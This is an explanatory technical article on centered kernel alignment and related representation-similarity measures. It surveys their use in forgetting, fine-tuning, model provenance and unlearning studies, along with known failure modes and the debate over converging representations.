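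How well the pattern of similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another depended mostly on the training objective. It carried over well among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less well among models trained to classify images or match them with captions. Architecture and size did not seem to matter much. Scores were fairly stable across datasets for pairs of models with very high or very low average scores, and varied most for pairs in the middle.

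Models with more similar representations, as measured by CKA, tended to have more similar accuracy on datasets covering a single domain, but the correlation was consistently low on specialized datasets, including medical images. A CKA score from one set of images is therefore weak evidence about how two models compare in general.

### Forgetting and fine-tuning

A network that learns a second task often loses its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three kinds of convolutional network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first task dropped. To find which layers were responsible, they used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second task. The early layers had barely changed, while the later ones had changed a lot.

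Ramasesh and colleagues then tested this by freezing and resetting layers. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. After training on the second task, resetting the last layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the early layers helped far less. Two common remedies for forgetting, replaying old training data and penalizing changes to important weights, both made the later layers more stable. But the researchers give an example of a method that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in the later layers. A low CKA score is therefore evidence that a layer has changed, but it takes other tests to find out whether the network has forgotten anything.

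The same question now arises with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model (Qwen 2.5) both ways. The two methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks much more.

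Shenfeld and colleagues used CKA to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations, because a lower benchmark score can have a superficial cause, such as the model picking up a new answer format. They compared representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new task, before and after fine-tuning. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. This supports the view that supervised fine-tuning altered the model more deeply.

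These numbers come from CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both models, so they are not comparable with ordinary CKA scores. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Change in the representations, measured as the plain distance between old and new activations, explained only 52% to 55%. The researchers did not test CKA itself as a predictor.

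### Tracing where a model came from

Companies that release a model's weights may want to know whether somebody else's model is a modified copy of theirs. Comparing the weights directly stops working after heavy retraining or after someone removes parts of the network. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply CKA to changes in the models' attention, meaning how much a model draws on each earlier word, rather than to ordinary activations. They write 60 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, three numbers summarize how each attention head (one of the units that compute attention) changes between the two prompts. Each model gets a table of these numbers with one row per prompt pair, and CKA compares the tables of two models. The models can have different numbers of layers and heads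 because only the rows have to match.

The method gave high similarity scores to models derived from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Llemma, which was trained on a further 700 billion tokens (word pieces), scored 0.986, while two methods that compare weights gave it about 0.51. Versions heavily pruned by removing whole parts of the network scored at least 0.988.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a wide gap between the scores of related models, above 0.98, and unrelated ones, below 0.22. Their larger test, with 36 related and 33 unrelated models, was less clear-cut. With a cutoff of 0.25, the method identified all 36 related models but also flagged 8 unrelated ones, a precision of 0.82. With a cutoff of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 of the 36 related ones. Anyone using such a score as evidence of copying would have to decide whether it is worse to flag an unrelated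 model or to miss a related one.

Comparing the models' internals worked better than comparing their behavior. Given a randomly chosen related model and a randomly chosen unrelated one, the new method scores the related one higher about 99% of the time, compared with 89% for a method based on the text that models generate. However, an existing method based on hidden representations did almost exactly as well as the new one, so the special prompts and attention differences added little on this measure. Comparing internals also requires access that the suspect model's owner may refuse.

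An attacker could try to remove the similarity through training. In one experiment, an attacker who knew 12 of the prompt pairs lowered the score on those pairs from 0.992 to 0.738, but the score on 60 new pairs was still 0.991. The experiment covered one pair of models and a short training run, so a more determined attacker might do better.

### Checking whether a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, for example after a privacy request, without retraining from scratch. The obvious test is whether the model can still recognize that data. Even if it can't, its internal representations can still contain the information, and someone with access to them could recover it.

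In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) used CKA to check for this in image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, made it forget one class, and compared it with the original network and one retrained without that class. They tested two of their own methods. POUR-P removes the direction associated with the forgotten class after the network has computed its features. POUR-D then trains the feature-computing layers to produce the same result. The table includes two older methods for comparison.

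| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | CKA with original, forgotten class | CKA with original, other classes | CKA with retrained, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Further training on the other classes | 0.0 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent (training to increase error on the class) | 15.4 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
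| POUR-P | 0.0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| POUR-D | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

POUR-P leaves the layers that compute the features unchanged, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. After POUR-P, the model never recognizes the forgotten class and keeps 95.0% accuracy on the others. But an attack that uses the features to guess whether an image was in the training data succeeded 56.7% of the time both before and after POUR-P.

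POUR-D changed the representation of the forgotten class and largely preserved those of the other classes. Gradient ascent changed the forgotten class's representation slightly more but also disturbed the others. Le and colleagues therefore combine the two comparisons into a single score, which is high only if the forgotten class's representation changes and the others stay the same.

An unlearned network can differ from the original without resembling one that never saw the data. On the forgotten class, POUR-D's similarity to the retrained network was 0.31, barely above the original network's 0.26. Further training on the other classes reached 0.63, but it requires data that may no longer be available. On CIFAR-100, the original network's similarity to the retrained network was 0.60 and POUR-D's was 0.57, so unlearning had brought the network no closer to one that had never seen the class.

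## When CKA gives misleading scores

### Information in small components

Linear CKA weights components by variance, so it can miss the loss of information in low-variance components. In the four-input example, deleting the second neuron of *X* leaves linear CKA at 0.97, even though the representation no longer distinguishes input a from b, or c from d.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for this effect in BERT, a Transformer language model. They took the last of its 12 layers, which has 768 neurons, and deleted its principal components starting with the smallest. As they went, they compared what remained with the full representation and trained a linear probe on it to classify sentences as positive or negative. The probe was 80% accurate on the full representation, and guessing would give 50%. They counted a change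 as detectable by a measure once it was larger, on that measure, than the difference between copies of BERT trained from different starting weights.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Exaggerated differences between retrained copies can't explain the ranking. They could make a measure do badly, because the threshold depends on them, but PWCCA exaggerates them most. PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two copies as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA distinguished the other copy's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, a gap of three layers, while Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights mainly add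 noise to the small components, which affect CCA too much and CKA hardly at all.

Procrustes distance is a compromise between the two. One centers both tables, divides each by its Frobenius norm, and finds the rotation or reflection *R* that brings *X* closest to *Y*. The squared mismatch that remains is

min ‖*Y* − *XR*‖² = 2 − 2‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space). The result lies between 0 and 2. Linear CKA starts from the same matrix *Y*ᵀ*X* but squares its entries, which favors large components further. In the four-input example, the second component of *X* has half the spread of the first. If you compare *X* with itself, the second component contributes a quarter as much as the first to the nuclear norm, but only a sixteenth as much to the numerator of CKA. Deleting it gives a squared Procrustes distance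 of 0.21, about a tenth of the maximum, while CKA falls by only 0.03.

Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples. In each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether those further from it were less accurate. The table shows the rank correlations between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

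| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights (BERT) | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and starting weights (BERT) | Probe on sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning (BERT) | Sentences designed to expose shortcuts | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning (BERT) | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
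| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning (BERT) | Numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Starting weights (ResNet-14) | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

CKA was best at tracking differences between layers, which is how researchers most often use it, and worst at tracking deletions, which are an artificial change. The third row is more worrying because CKA was the least sensitive measure to variation between retrained copies of BERT. Some of that variation matters, since the copies had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on difficult ones. In the last three rows, no measure predicted performance on unfamiliar data well.

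### A few displaced points

CKA can also change drastically when only some of the inputs move. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about what they call subset translation, which shifts one group of inputs in a copy of a representation by the same distance in the same direction. The arrangement of inputs within the shifted group stays the same, as does the arrangement of the remaining inputs. As the distance grows, the shift becomes the copy's dominant component, and the copy's similarity matrix reflects little except which inputs moved. CKA between the original and the copy then approaches a fixed limit, which is usually low.

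If only one of the *n* inputs moves, the limit is

(‖*x*‖² / average ‖*x*ᵢ‖²) · √PR / (*n* − 1)

Here *x* is the moved input's original position relative to the center. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. It is close to 1 if one component dominates and equals the number of components if all are the same size. Moving input a of the four-input example far away lowers CKA from 1 to 0.40. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a moved input that started at a typical distance from the center, the limit of CKA is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

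Such a shift doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this with the last layer before the output of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of some images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move very far.

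Switching to an RBF kernel is not a reliable fix. In an experiment with two clouds of 10,000 artificial points each, moving one cloud made both linear and RBF CKA drop below 0.2, except when the RBF kernel had a narrow bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. RBF CKA with that bandwidth was unaffected, but it was less informative in other tests.

The researchers also retrained networks to keep their original outputs while matching a chosen heatmap of CKA scores between layers. The target heatmaps included pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The original network was 85.9% accurate, and the networks trained to match pictures were between 85.3% and 85.7% accurate. Another network kept 85.5% accuracy while showing high similarity between all its layers. In its last hidden layer, some images from one class now lay far from all the other images. The training objective did not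 specify this shift, but it is the kind that the theorem describes.

These networks did have altered representations, so their scores were not calculation errors. The experiment undermines conclusions about how a network behaves that are based on its CKA map.

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, since many applications may never involve such shifts. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. The block structure shows that similar distortions can arise in ordinary training, so CKA is worth recalculating without the inputs that have the largest activations.

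### Same function, different representation

Copying neurons can change CKA without changing a network's function. Suppose you replace the second neuron of *X* with 100 identical copies, each with the original's outgoing weights divided by 100. The next layer receives the same input, but the CKA between the new representation and *X* is 0.28.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses copied neurons in the same way to prove a similar result for representational similarity analysis. The two networks compute the same function, but their similarity score approaches a limit below 1 as the number of copies grows. The paper's main theorems are more encouraging, but they cover minimal networks, which lack such redundancy. If two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and linear maps with a constant shift relate their representations at two successive layers, then their individual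 neurons must also correspond, up to scale. Large trained networks can be far from minimal, as the redundant layers inside blocks show.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyzed two-layer linear networks and found that they can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different representations. A network needed a task-specific representation to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to generalize well or to be robust to noisy inputs. If practical training favors robustness to weight noise, similar representations may be more common than the function alone would require.

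*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compares eight pretrained vision models by training probes to recover physical measurements from their features. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had almost no correlation (0.03) with the difference in probe accuracy. SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of 0.41, but the shares of variance their probes explained differed by 0.008. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a higher CKA, 0.88, but a larger difference, 0.033. However, several of the models were about equally accurate, which left little difference for any measure to predict.

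### Too few inputs

Even unrelated representations can get a high score if there are too few inputs. If you shuffle the rows of *Y* in the four-input example so that its inputs no longer match those of *X*, CKA is still 0.57 on average over all possible orders. The score stays high because the diagonal entries of the similarity matrices, which hold each input's similarity to itself, are positive in any order. These entries account for 40 of the 80 in the original sum.

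In general, the average CKA over random pairings is √(PR*ₓ* · PR*ᵧ*)/(*n* − 1), where PR*ₓ* and PR*ᵧ* are the participation ratios of *X* and *Y*. The inflation is therefore worst for representations that use many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For two layers of pure noise with *p* neurons each, CKA is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1). With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.5 for 1,000 neurons and 0.91 for 10,000. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that statisticians already knew the general formula for the RV coefficient.

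Neuroscientists are especially likely to run into this problem because brain recordings are expensive and often have many more measurement points than stimuli. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two image networks with recordings from people looking at pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Shuffling the real recordings lowered the score only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

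The remedy is to leave out the diagonals. Let *K̃* and *L̃* be the two similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. The corrected estimator of HSIC, which Song and coworkers derived, is

HSICᵤ = [tr(*K̃L̃*) + (**1**ᵀ*K̃***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L̃***1**)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀ*K̃L̃***1**/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

The first term, tr(*K̃L̃*), sums the products of matching entries for pairs of different inputs. The other two terms do the centering without reintroducing the diagonal entries. For a fixed set of neurons, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over random samples of inputs equals the value that unlimited data would give.

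Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC terms in the formula. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the four-input example it is 0.69 instead of 0.86, and its average over all shufflings is exactly 0. Murphy and colleagues found that it was about 0 for random and shuffled brain data. It stayed slightly positive for the real fMRI recordings but not for MEG, so most of the apparent resemblance had come from the shape of the data. An updated version of Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 paper had already described this correction, but Murphy and colleagues point out that researchers kept publishing uncorrected scores.

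The same estimator allows CKA to be calculated in small batches when the activations for all inputs do not fit in memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used this version, called minibatch CKA, for their large networks. It averages each of the three HSIC values over many batches before dividing. With ordinary HSIC, each batch's value would be biased upward because the sample is small, and averaging would not remove that bias.

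Debiased CKA is still not strictly unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In November 2026, *Centered Kernel Distance* proved that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. The squared centered kernel distance does have one, because it equals HSIC(*K*, *K*) + HSIC(*L*, *L*) − 2 HSIC(*K*, *L*), and combining unbiased estimates of the three terms gives an unbiased total. The estimator also corrects for having sampled only some of the neurons, by leaving out products that pair a neuron with itself. This matters mainly for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the cells in a region.

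The same work shows that the error depends on the number of inputs and neurons, but not on how complex the inputs are. Adding pictures to an experiment that records only a few neurons eventually stops reducing the error, and the most efficient design has similar numbers of pictures and neurons. The researchers do not claim that this distance is generally preferable to other measures, and they acknowledge that its sensitivity to the overall scale of the activations may be undesirable.

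### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Sample size has become central to a dispute over whether AI models are converging on a common way of representing the world. In 2024, Huh and coworkers proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. One can test this by giving pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then checking whether the representations become more similar as the models improve.

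According to Shi and colleagues, the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis was neighbor overlap. For each picture–caption pair, this is the fraction of its *k* nearest other pairs that are the same in both models' representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the support as broader, including global measures such as CKA, which compare all the distances and not just which pairs are nearest.

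Gröger and colleagues argue that CKA scores are inflated for larger models for two reasons. Larger models have wider layers, which raise CKA when the number of inputs stays the same. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the highest score among all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions and recalculated the highest score each time. They then rescaled the scores so that zero was the level shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time, while a perfect score remained 1. They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures.

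Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap and near 0.87 for CKNNA, the variant of CKA restricted to neighbors. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth, which compares distances between nearby inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are converging on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart those inputs are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

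Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration itself can remove a trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest participation ratio. If that ratio grows quickly with model size, the amount subtracted can grow faster than the score, even if other layers match best. They measured the trend in CKA with model size in four families of language models, on a scale where 1 means that larger models always scored higher.

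| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. Calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06, even when they used the highest score. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families included only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depended on how they prepared the activations. For BLOOMZ, normalizing them differently changed the trend at middle layers from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap.

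Neighbor overlap also depends on sample size. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384 and kept *k* at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more pictures, each picture's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it, so the models have to match on finer distinctions. Overlap was much more stable when *k* grew in proportion to the number of pictures.
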